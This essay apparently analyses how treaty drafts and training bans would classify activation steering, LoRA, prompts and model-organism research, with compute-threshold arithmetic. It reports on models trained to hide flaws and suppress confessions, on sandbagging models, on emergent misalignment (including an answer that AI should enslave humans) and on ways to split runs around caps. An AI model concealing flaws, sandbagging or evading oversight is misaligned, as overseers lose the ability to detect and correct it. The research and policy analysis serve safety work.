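The last step of a layer multiplies its input *x* by a weight matrix W and adds a list of constants *b*, the bias term. Biases are parameters like any others, and they sit in the weight file. If a researcher steers the result, she gets

Wx + b + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is an unsteered layer with the bias b + αv. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to treat steering as a special case of a weight update. Some models have no bias term here, which is equivalent to b = 0, so someone editing the weights would have to add a new entry to the file.

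Ablation has a weight equivalent too. The signal is the sum of everything the layers have written to it, plus the starting values that the model looks up for each token. Removing the part along *v* from every contribution therefore removes it from the sum. For a single contribution:

(I − vvᵀ)(Wx + b) = [(I − vvᵀ)W]x + (I − vvᵀ)b

Multiplying each matrix and bias that writes to the signal by (I − vvᵀ) produces a model that behaves like the original with v permanently ablated. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) describes this equivalence, and *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls the two versions "mathematically identical in effect".

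A lab could get the same answers from an untouched weight file plus a few lines of code, or from an edited file with no extra code. Only editing the file would change its weight hash, a short fingerprint of the weights. The lab could also load the untouched file and edit the weights in the chips' memory without ever saving them.

The equivalence holds only when the same steering is applied at the same strength to every token, and researchers often want something more selective. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) found that steering corrected some wrong answers but spoiled some right ones, so its method steers only when a small classifier predicts that the model will fail. No fixed change to a bias can reproduce this. Patching normally isn't equivalent to a fixed weight change either, because the inserted values come from another run and go to a single token.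 But always replacing one component's output with the same saved values would be equivalent to setting that component's matrix to zero and its bias to those values.

For small changes, the similarity extends well beyond constant vectors. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows mathematically that a small change to the signal can imitate much of what a small change to the weights does. The paper also tests trained add-ons that adjust the signal after each layer by an amount that depends on the signal itself. These came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning while training only 0.04% as many parameters as the model has. The two methods are not interchangeable, because fine-tuning part of a layer changes only what that part adds to the signal, while steering after the layer also changes what was already there. Training both at once beat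 either method alone by up to 3.8%.

### Add-on weights, prompts, memory and tools

LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, lies between steering and full fine-tuning. The lab leaves W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product it adds:

W → W + BA

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the weight matrix W has about 16.8 million entries. A LoRA of rank 4 (the width of the thin matrices) has 32,768 numbers, and a steering vector has 4,096. A lab can store the LoRA in a separate file and attach it when needed, or merge it into W and save a new weight file. The model gives the same answers either way, apart from rounding differences.

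Prompts change the signal through the model's ordinary input. The model computes each new token from the earlier ones, so an instruction or a worked example alters *h* at every later step. Adila and colleagues cite research that interprets examples in a prompt as an implicit weight update, possibly one as simple as a rank-1 LoRA. Stored memory consists of notes that the scaffold saves and adds to a later prompt. Tools mostly work the same way, since the model receives search or calculation results as text. With longer reasoning, the model writes the extra text itself.

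The boundary between changing a model and using it is unclear. A worked example in a prompt can have an effect similar to that of a small LoRA, but hardly anyone would call writing a prompt training.

### What the treaty draft would cover

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues defines a training run as any process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. It defines parameters as specifications of how information propagates through the network, such as weights and biases. A separate definition covers the methods used to create frontier models, from architectures to data curation, but excludes methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting.

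Adding an averaged steering vector while the model runs is not training by this definition, because it involves no optimisation. It probably isn't a frontier method either. If a researcher writes the vector into the model's biases, the parameters do change, but only by averaging and adding, so there is still no optimisation. On a literal reading, this is not a training run either, but the exclusion for methods like prompting no longer applies.

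Researchers can also find a vector by optimisation. They freeze all the original weights, run the model on a set of problems, and use gradients to adjust *v* until the answers improve. A vector that stays on permanently acts as a bias, so it too specifies how information propagates. The search for it would then be a training run, even if nobody edits the weight file. That seems right, because Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, describe the vectors they trained this way as layer-wise biases.

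Some cases fall in between. A researcher who computes a vector by averaging usually still has to choose which layers to steer and how strongly. If she tries 50 strengths and keeps the one that scores best, she has done a search, though only over a single number.

The classification would rarely matter for small models, because the draft leaves training runs below 10²² FLOP unregulated. By the rule of thumb for training compute, a model with 8 billion parameters would have to process about 200 billion tokens to reach that limit. GSM8K, a standard set of grade-school maths problems, has about 8,800 training examples, so a lab training such a model on it would have to process more than 20 million tokens per example to reach the limit.

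The draft's limits on research may matter more, because the commentary on them counts better inference algorithms as algorithmic progress. According to another comment, a new prompting method might make an old model perform much better, and the coalition's technical body should watch for this. So using a prompt is allowed, but research into much better prompts or steering methods could become restricted.

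Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because, in August 2025, it was not obvious that running existing models could do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. They accept that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments would also have to control inference, which would require more invasive measures. In Anthropic's 2026 studies, models with frozen weights carried out research for days, which weakens the case for leaving inference uncontrolled.

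### Can steering make a model more capable?

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) steered base models, which are trained only to predict text, to behave more like reasoning models, which are trained further to work through problems at length. They sorted sentences from reasoning models' work into types, such as checking a result or backtracking, and optimised a vector for each type and one general vector. While the base model wrote a solution, a reasoning model processed the same text. A classifier used the reasoning model's activations to choose the next type of step, and the system added the matching vector to the base model's activations.

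The best of the ten results came from Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B as its guide. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, steering raised the base model's accuracy from 63.4% to 84.4%. QwQ-32B, the reasoning model, scored 86.4%, so steering closed 91% of the gap while acting on 12% of the tokens. The same pair closed 58% of a much smaller gap on GSM8K. The other four pairs used reasoning models trained to imitate the output of a stronger model, and on MATH500 they closed between 3.5% and 58% of the gap.

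Two details weaken the claim that the base model needed only to know when to use skills it already had. The general vector alone, which involves no choice between types of step, brought the best pair to 76.8%, nearly two-thirds of the gain. The reasoning model also helped pick the words, because the system tried several steering strengths at each steered token and kept the candidate to which the reasoning model assigned the highest probability. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a base model could do this without help from a more capable model. A lab subject to a ban could use the method to imitate a reasoning model it already has, but probably not to surpass it.

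Sinii and colleagues steered models without needing a second model at run time. They froze all the original weights and used reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, to train one vector per layer. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, this meant training about 130,000 numbers. Its accuracy on GSM8K rose from 66.0% to 87.2%, the same as with full fine-tuning. Across all 16 combinations of model, training set and test set, steering matched or beat full fine-tuning in six and was never more than 7 percentage points worse.

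Some of the other gains look larger than they are. In tests by Sinii and colleagues, the base version of Llama-3.1-8B went from 1% to 70% on GSM8K, but Venhoff and colleagues measured 38% for the same base model without steering. The 1% is probably so low because Sinii and colleagues gave credit only for correct answers in a set format, which an untrained model seldom produces. Much of the improvement may therefore be in how the model formats its answers. The comparison also suggests that prompts and scoring can greatly affect a capability measurement.

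Later work supports the general finding but gives reasons for caution. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that steering scored within about 7% of fine-tuning on logic puzzles for two model families and did better for a third. Xu and colleagues found that stronger interventions moved the model further towards the target concept but made its text less coherent and relevant. The same happened with LoRA and direct weight changes, so the problem isn't specific to steering.

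According to *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025), vectors that made a reasoning model backtrack did not have this effect on its base model. Those vectors were computed from activations, whereas Venhoff and colleagues optimised theirs, which may explain why the results differed. If so, the legal distinction between computing a vector and training one reflects a difference in how powerful the vectors are.

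All of these experiments used small or medium-sized open models, mostly on mathematics or logic. Researchers usually interpret steering as bringing out skills the model acquired earlier. The leading models of late 2026 have already had extensive reasoning training, so steering may have less to bring out in them. The more relevant result for a frozen assistant is that, on a narrow task, a trained vector can do nearly as much as fine-tuning. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) found that trained vectors often keep part of their benefit in a closely related model, so a vector can remain useful after the model it was trained on is replaced.

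A scaffold can also raise capability without any of this, as the shared forum did for the agents in the August study. Longer reasoning has helped enough on hard problems that Scher and colleagues list it as an early sign that limits on training computation may stop working. But it doesn't help everywhere. On the logic puzzles, models that reasoned step by step scored 12% to 64% lower than steered ones.

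### Four possible tests

A legislature could ask whether the weight file changed, whether the model's behaviour changed, whether the change persists after the experiment, or whether someone optimised the change for capability. The table lists the answers to these questions, assuming that the averaged vector and the ablation are used only to suppress the model's suspicion that it is being tested.

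| Intervention | File changed? | Behaviour changed? | Persists? | Optimised for capability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering with an averaged vector, one experiment | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same vector, left on permanently | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| The same vector, written into the biases | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ablation, one experiment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Ablation, left on permanently | No | Yes | Yes | No |
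| Ablation, written into the matrices | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Patching | No | Yes, in that run | No | No |
| Vector trained on maths problems, left on | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LoRA in a separate file | No | Yes | While attached | If trained for it |
| LoRA merged into the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | If trained for it |
| Prompt | No | Yes | If reused | If tuned for it |
| Stored memory | No | Yes | Yes | If selected for it |
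| Tools | No | Yes | While installed | If chosen for it |
| Longer reasoning | No | Yes | If it is the default | If tuned for it |

The file test is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to get around. A lab could keep the original file frozen, attach a trained vector or a LoRA to it, and get nearly the benefit of fine-tuning. The behaviour test is too broad, since it covers every row and would forbid a researcher to reword a prompt. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes close to the behaviour test when it lists a system's ability to modify its own functions as a precursor trait. An assistant with permission to steer models might have that ability if it could also steer itself.

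A persistence test would separate experiments from lasting changes and exempt the test-awareness studies, but it would also ban the memory files and tools that keep a frozen assistant useful. The capability test fits the purpose of a ban best, but it again requires judging intentions. This is simple for a vector trained on maths problems and much harder for one that makes an assistant better at finding flaws in other models.

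A combination of tests might work better than any single one. The law could treat numbers as weights if someone fitted them by optimisation and they act inside the network from one session to the next, wherever the lab stores them. This would cover LoRA and trained vectors in regular use, but not patching, short steering experiments, ordinary prompts, memory or tools. A lab could therefore still make its assistant considerably more able through the scaffold. The lab with the cheating assistant could compute a vector by averaging and leave it switched on, but it could not train one on examples of cheating.

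## Could researchers still train flawed models and small research models?

To learn whether a steering vector stops a model from cheating or only hides the cheating, researchers need a model that they already know cheats. Testing any auditing method likewise requires a model with a known flaw, so researchers use a model organism, a model in which they planted the flaw themselves. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, call this testing against a "known ground truth".

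Training flawed models for research became common after a 2024 paper on "sleeper agents", models that misbehaved only when a trigger appeared and continued to do so after safety training. A prompt can also make a model act out a flaw without training, but the result is cruder, so researchers need training runs to make good model organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) found that prompted behaviour appeared in up to 12.5% of unrelated conversations, compared with at most 1% for models trained to have the same flaws.

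### From a chosen flaw to a blind test

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 organisms from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. They started with 14 flaws, such as agreeing with users who are wrong, inventing citations about AI safety, and quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions.

Next the team generated training data. For half of the organisms, another AI model acted out the flaw in 3,000 conversations, and the team added 3,000 ordinary conversations so that the organism would behave normally most of the time. For the other half, the team generated 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which a model had shown the flaw. Training a LoRA for one pass through the data was enough to instil the behaviour.

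Many of the models then admitted the flaw when asked, which made them too easy to audit. The team collected the prompts that drew confessions, had an AI model rewrite the answers to remove the confessions, and trained the flawed models again. Those that also learned from the original confessions, as examples of what to avoid, hid their flaws better than those that learned only from the rewritten answers.

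To confirm each flaw, the team ran 50 scenarios designed to bring it out and compared the results with those of the original Llama. Every organism showed its flaw more strongly than Llama did. But a model that misbehaves all the time would also pass this test. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, therefore recommend measuring two rates:

r = share of prompts containing the trigger on which the flaw appears

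r_c = share of the same prompts, with the trigger removed, on which the flaw appears

A good organism has a high r and a low r_c. It should also keep the general knowledge and conversational ability of the model it came from, and its reasoning and activations should look natural. None of the 11 earlier projects that Wang and colleagues reviewed had reported on all of these properties.

Finally, the organism goes to auditors who don't know the flaw. An AI assistant could choose the flaw, write the documents, run the confirmation tests and do the audit using only inference. Under a ban on AI-run training, a person would need to do only the training.

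### What the blind tests found

Anthropic ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. Its researchers trained a model to exploit errors in the reward model (the program that scores answers during training) and to conceal this objective. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams that investigated found the objective. Human teams can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic researchers later had AI agents repeat the investigation.

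AuditBench extends this approach to many organisms. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its flaw, and a run succeeded if any guess was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The success rate rose to 58.0% with the best extra tool, which used a helper model to write many varied openings for the organism to continue as plain text. Tools that read or altered internal signals did worse than this tool, and steering the organism towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because steered models reported flaws they did not have.

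The way the team trained the organism affected the results as much as the tool did. Averaged across tools, agents succeeded in 51.3% of runs on models trained on documents and only lightly trained to conceal the flaw. They succeeded in 22.2% of runs on models trained on conversations and given stronger concealment training, and with most tools they did worse on these models than with chat alone. Sheshadri and colleagues admit that nobody knows which of these organisms best resembles a future model that develops a flaw on its own. Auditing tools therefore need to be tested on more than one organism.

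The UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a harder game. One team prepared five models. Two sandbagged, meaning they did worse on tests than they could, and the other three were harmless decoys with odd habits. After 160 person-hours, the auditing team had classified one of the five correctly and had wrongly accused all three decoys of sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues then gave the auditors another 80 hours and let them train the models, after which the auditors classified two of the five correctly. One game with five models is too small to give a reliable success rate, but the most useful method was itself a training run. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer restored the sandbaggers' full performance, though it also improved some of the decoys.

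The wording of an exemption matters here. If people had to make the flawed models but an AI assistant could audit them, a ban on AI-run training would still keep the assistant from using this method.

### Flaws that nobody intended

Researchers sometimes train a model to have one fault and find that it has others. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes a case first reported in 2025. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave misaligned answers to 20% of a set of questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some answers, it said that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate after fine-tuning was about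 50%.

Comparison models helped narrow down the cause of this "emergent misalignment". Models trained on secure code did not develop it, and neither did models trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns something about the intent behind the code as well as the code itself.

The 20% is probably a high estimate. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original team picked the eight questions for their interesting answers, and that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, but of the 12 open models they tested, only two showed it in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters.

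The studies also disagree about whether stopping training early prevents misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models learned most of the coding task before they became misaligned, so stopping early usually avoided the problem. Betley and colleagues, who tracked a 32-billion-parameter model during training, doubted that this would work. The answer would be of immediate practical use because companies routinely fine-tune models for narrow tasks, but researchers will have to train more deliberately flawed models to find it.

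Some research on the causes of misalignment doesn't require training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) extracts the internal directions linked to a model's persona from a frozen model. But testing whether fine-tuning uses those directions required model organisms, three of which another team had already published. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the cause remains unsettled because researchers have tested each explanation on a different mix of code, data and models. A fair comparison requires training one set of organisms, with harmless counterparts, and testing every explanation on that set.

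### Interpretability tools are trained models too

The ban would also affect tools for reading a model's internal signals. Probes are the smallest of these. A sparse autoencoder is larger, and it approximates the signal *h* as a weighted sum of vectors:

h ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₙdₙ

The vectors d₁ to dₙ form a dictionary, and for any given signal most of the weights c₁ to cₙ are zero. Training finds a dictionary that reproduces each signal well from a few vectors, but it does not reveal what the vectors mean. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes how a person or a model then names each vector by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. An AI assistant could do the naming under any of the rules, since naming is inference, but not the training.

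Newer tools turn signals directly into text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. One turns a signal into a description in English, and the other tries to rebuild the signal from that description alone:

h → description → ĥ

The closer ĥ is to *h*, the higher the reward for both. Agents with these tools did better at auditing a deliberately misaligned model than agents without them. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) takes a related approach that requires training two networks, one to compress the signals into a few concepts and another to use those concepts to answer questions about the model's behaviour.

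Building such a tool also requires judging when to stop training. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested whether the descriptions reveal, for example, that a hint misled the model or that the model made something up without saying so. Every score rose early in training, but longer training lowered some of them. Someone therefore has to test saved versions along the way and decide whether to continue. An assistant could run those tests, but under a strict ban a person would have to make each decision.

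A minimum size would exempt probes from the ban, but not all interpretability tools, because some are full language models. A rule based on training method wouldn't exempt those either, since they are trained with next-token prediction and reinforcement learning, as chatbots are. It might be better to let an AI system train a tool if the model under study stays unchanged and the tool only interprets recorded signals. Without such an exemption, the AI system could still use existing tools on existing models, but it would fall behind when new models appeared, because sparse autoencoders have to be trained separately for each model.

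### What an organism costs

The computation involved is small. Suppose a lab fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, which is about what 40,000 documents of 2,500 tokens each would contain. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁸ = 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP

The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues requires approval only for training runs above 10²² FLOP, about 240 times this estimate. Training a LoRA would take roughly a third less computation than the estimate, because the program doesn't have to compute corrections for the frozen weights. Together, 56 full runs of this size would use less than a quarter of the threshold for a single run.

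Many deliberately flawed models take far less compute to train. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) made models of 7 to 20 billion parameters sycophantic by training them on about 20 examples, repeated ten times. If each example had 1,000 tokens, training the largest model this way would take about 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, or roughly 1/400,000 of the threshold.

Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100 chips, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would need 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP under favourable conditions. At that speed, training the 70-billion-parameter model organism would take 44 minutes. The draft would therefore let researchers train most model organisms without asking permission. For larger runs, its technical body may exempt certain activities, including safety evaluations.

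A ban on AI-run training would affect this work more than a limit on computation would, but probably less than it would affect Anthropic's automated researchers, which depended on hundreds of quick trials. The AuditBench organisms needed about 84 runs, if the 28 combinations of flaw and training data each had one initial run and two versions of concealment training. A person could decide on that many runs during a project. Szablewski and colleagues' study would have been more tedious with a person deciding on each run, because they adjusted the training of many variants until each showed its flaw about equally often.

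Supporters of a strict ban who do not trust AI systems with alignment research will want a person to decide when to train a deceptive model. In this case, leaving the decision to a person would cause relatively little delay.

### Do small organisms represent frontier models?

Critics of model organism research can argue that studying a 1-billion-parameter model with an artificial flaw may teach researchers little about a frontier model that developed a flaw on its own. The results on emergent misalignment partly support this objection. A lab that had trained only small open models on insecure code would have concluded that the effect hardly exists.

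Size explains only part of this, though. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama on risky financial advice, and the model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%. Betley and colleagues cite work that used other kinds of bad advice and found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters. A small model may therefore be adequate for studying some faults but useless for others, and researchers can't always tell which beforehand.

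The artificial training is harder to correct for. Szablewski and colleagues trained 61 organisms of about 1 billion parameters with three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, and the method greatly affected how easily interpretability tools could find a quirk. The quirk was often harder to find when they mixed it into a stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how a real flaw might arise. Earlier successes with narrowly trained organisms may therefore make the tools look better than they are.

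Clumsy training can also damage an organism in ways that make a tool look worse than it is. Wang and colleagues retrained 80 published organisms with a gentler method that uses pairs of better and worse answers. This restored much of their lost ability and made their reasoning look more natural. The more an organism's general abilities improved, the better one of the nine tools tested became at revealing its hidden rule.

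Wang and colleagues also repair organisms by blending their weights with those of the original model:

W = (1 − q) × W_original + q × W_organism

A *q* of 1 gives the organism and a *q* of 0 gives the original. A value in between may keep most of the flaw with less of the damage. Because blending is only arithmetic, a ban on AI-run training might let an assistant do it, but a rule requiring human approval of weight changes would not.

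These problems are a reason to train more kinds of organism, including large ones, and to be careful about conclusions from any single kind. The draft's compute threshold would leave room for this. Training all 671 billion parameters of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest open model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested, on 100 million tokens would take about 4 × 10²⁰ FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the threshold. The most realistic method is harder to use on frontier models because it requires the original training data and procedure, which companies rarely publish.

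### Conditions for making a dangerous model

A deliberately flawed model is also a hazard. Someone could steal it, give it access to real systems, or use its output carelessly. How much danger it adds depends largely on the model it came from. Anyone can already fine-tune an open model on a few examples to make it behave badly, so one more registered copy in a laboratory adds little danger. An unreleased frontier model trained to conceal its aims would be more dangerous.

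A legislature could permit organisms on conditions such as these:

| Condition | What the lab would have to do | Cost to the research |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Record the base model, data and purpose before training | Small, if one entry can cover a whole set |
| Stated flaw | Name the flaw and the test that will confirm it; choose a harmless flaw where one will do | Unexpected flaws require an amended entry |
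| Base model no stronger than those already released | Start from a model that is already available | Faults found only in newer models are out of reach |
| Isolation | Run the organism without internet access or live tools | Realistic tests of agents are harder |
| Deletion | Erase the weights after the study | Other teams must retrain the organism to check the results |
| No reuse in products | Keep the organism's weights and outputs out of product training | The lab must track where its training data comes from |

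The limit on the base model would contain the hazard most, but it would also weaken the research most, since some faults are more common in stronger models. A regulator could grant exceptions for unreleased models under closer supervision. The register would depend on researchers reporting honestly, because nobody monitoring large data centres would notice a 44-minute job on 16 chips.

Deleting organisms conflicts with current practice. Sheshadri, Szablewski, Taylor and their colleagues all published theirs for others to use, and the persona study shows the benefit of sharing them. There is little reason to require deletion when the quirk is harmless. When the flaw is dangerous, the lab could delete the model but keep its data and training instructions on the register so that approved teams can rebuild it, though a rebuilt organism may not behave identically.

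The rule against reuse has to cover a model organism's outputs as well as its weights. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) had a GPT-4.1 made misaligned by training on insecure code write sequences of numbers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained an ordinary GPT-4.1 on the rest. The new model gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the comparison models. Training on worked solutions to school maths problems had a similar effect, even though the researchers had removed wrong answers and any sign of misalignment.

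A theorem in the same paper helps explain this. If two networks start from the same weights and one takes a small training step, training the other to imitate its output moves the second in a similar direction, or at least never in the opposite one. This holds whatever the output is about. In the experiments, traits passed between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which probably share a starting point, but not between models with different origins.

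Filtering a model organism's output is therefore a poor safeguard when the output is used to train a product built on the same base model. An exemption could ban that training, even on filtered output, and still let a lab train a monitor on the organism's transcripts, provided the monitor is built on an unrelated model.

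## Can a limit on computing power separate safety experiments from capabilities work?

Model organisms, probes and trial fine-tunes need far less computation than training a frontier model. A ban could therefore let an AI assistant run any training job below a stated number of FLOP, whatever the job's purpose. The August study, in which Claude agents trained faults out of small models, would fall below quite a low limit. Each of its 1,601 attempts took about 30 minutes on one chip. If the chip was an H100 running at full speed, the attempts used less than 3 × 10²¹ FLOP in total.

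MIRI's treaty draft has the most detailed limits of this kind, but they apply to all training, whether a person or an AI system runs it.

### The draft's limits and the reasons for them

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report, approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The lab submits its code, data and a FLOP estimate; US and Chinese inspectors on site approve the run in writing; only listed techniques are allowed |
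| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, unless the coalition grants an exemption |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they limit training computation as a proxy. They set the upper limit at 10²⁴ FLOP because they did not expect models below it to be dangerous with the methods of August 2025, and because it left some margin for better methods. DeepSeek-V3, which was near the state of the art at the time, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

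By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and many of their developers had published the weights. No treaty could stop people from running the models with published weights. The separate limit of 10²³ FLOP is meant to stop people from greatly modifying them.

The lower threshold is high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, and models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless. Monitoring the runs above it would also show the coalition's technical body how far methods had improved despite the research ban. Scher and colleagues call all these numbers best guesses.

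The lower threshold also matches the limit on unmonitored hardware. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so 16 of them need

10²² ÷ (16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 632,000 seconds ≈ 7.3 days

The draft gives the same figure, but it assumes that the lab uses 8-bit arithmetic, which is twice as fast as 16-bit, and gets half the theoretical rate. A lab that used 16-bit arithmetic and got 40% of the theoretical rate would need about 18 days. It would need five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, compared with two in the draft. The draft's estimate of what a small cluster can do is therefore optimistic, which is the safer error when setting a limit.

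### What a ceiling does well

A lab can calculate how much computing power a training run will use before starting it, so it knows whether the run is lawful under a limit. Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a lab might learn only after training that its model has a forbidden trait. An official applying a limit does not need to ask why the lab wants the model, or whether a person or an AI assistant launched the run. Arms-control treaties have used numerical caps for similar reasons.

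Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated how ready various control measures were. They saw no technological hurdle to defining compute thresholds, but thought capability thresholds would take significant effort. The rating covers only defining a threshold, and checking how much computation a lab has used is harder.

### Splitting a large project into small runs

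The draft's thresholds apply to each run, so a lab could train 100 models with 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each, a total of 9 × 10²³, without needing approval for any of them. The draft partly covers this case because it defines a training run to include large-scale searches over hyperparameters, the settings that people choose before training starts. Training the 100 models to find the best settings would therefore arguably count as one large run. But a lab testing 100 different ideas could argue that it was conducting 100 small runs, and an official would have to decide whether to accept that.

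Training a single model in 100 stages is more dangerous, because each stage would start from the weights the previous one produced, and the final model would have received 9 × 10²³ FLOP of training. The draft's definitions leave unclear whether compute from successive runs on the same weights is added together. A sound rule would keep a running total of the compute used to train each set of weights and apply that total to every copy. For models trained before the ban, the total should start at zero, since otherwise nobody could fine-tune a large open model.

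Hardware limits the damage outside monitored facilities. The 100 runs would take almost 22 months on 16 H100s at full rate. But 1,600 H100s in a monitored data centre could finish them in a week, and the draft exempts runs of this size from oversight there too.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) describes another kind of cap, a budget for the total computation each researcher or developer uses, for example 10²¹ FLOP a month. The budget could reset at regular intervals or after an audit. Sixteen H100s running at full speed would use up 10²¹ FLOP in less than 18 hours. The budget would cover all computation, so a legislature that wanted to leave inference uncapped would have to count training separately. The table applies four caps to training alone.

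| Cap | August study, 3 × 10²¹ in total | 100 runs of 9 × 10²¹ | How a lab might evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²² per run | Free | Free | Divide the work into more runs |
| 10²² per project | Free | Approval needed from the second run | Register one project as several |
| 10²² per lab per year | Free, but uses almost a third of the allowance | Approval needed from the second run | Set up several companies |
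| 10²¹ per lab per month | Spread over three months | Spread over 75 years | Set up several companies |

A project cap requires someone to decide what counts as a project, which brings back some of the judgement that a ceiling was supposed to avoid. An annual cap is harder to evade, but it gives a lab with 200 safety researchers the same allowance as a lab with five. It also makes researchers choose between a few large experiments and many small ones. A per-run ceiling combined with an annual cap would work better than either alone, because the ceiling limits how capable any one model can become and the cap limits how widely a lab can search for better methods. The annual cap could then be perhaps ten times the per-run ceiling.

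### Better methods wear the ceiling down

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less training compute. If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, then in *t* years a model trained with *C* FLOP will perform as well as one trained with *C* × *g*ᵗ FLOP today. Scher and colleagues use a factor of 3, so after three years, training with 10²² FLOP would give the performance that takes 10²² × 3³ = 2.7 × 10²³ FLOP now.

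The true factor is very uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study's range of 2 to 6. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) looked for models that matched earlier ones with less computation and found yearly factors from 2 to 400. The median was around 10, but the paper describes this method as quite unreliable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reviewed such estimates in *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Its best guess is also 10, with an 80% chance that the true factor is between 2 and 50.

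MIRI has published a higher figure than the one in its treaty draft. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examined models from 2023 to 2025 and found factors of 16 to 60 a year, depending on the averaging method. Its forecast for the following year was about 20, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

| Yearly factor | Where it comes from | What 10²² FLOP buys after three years, in today's FLOP | Years until 10²² buys what 10²⁴ buys today |
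|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end for *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Epoch AI | 8 × 10²² | 6.6 |
| 3 | Scher and colleagues | 2.7 × 10²³ | 4.2 |
| 10 | Epoch AI, best guess | 10²⁵ | 2.0 |
| 20 | MIRI, expected value | 8 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 |
| 60 | MIRI, highest average | 2.2 × 10²⁷ | 1.1 |

The bottom rows probably exaggerate the danger. They describe catch-up progress, which means matching a level that another model has already reached. Part of that progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training computation. Distillation reduces the computation needed for existing abilities without necessarily producing new ones, and the draft already lets people run existing models. The worrying case for the draft is a small training run that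 produces a model more capable than any that existed when the halt began.

These rates also come from years in which research was unrestricted. The draft would ban most work on better training methods, partly to stop this erosion. A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would allow that work, so a ceiling in its safety exemption would weaken at roughly the full rate.

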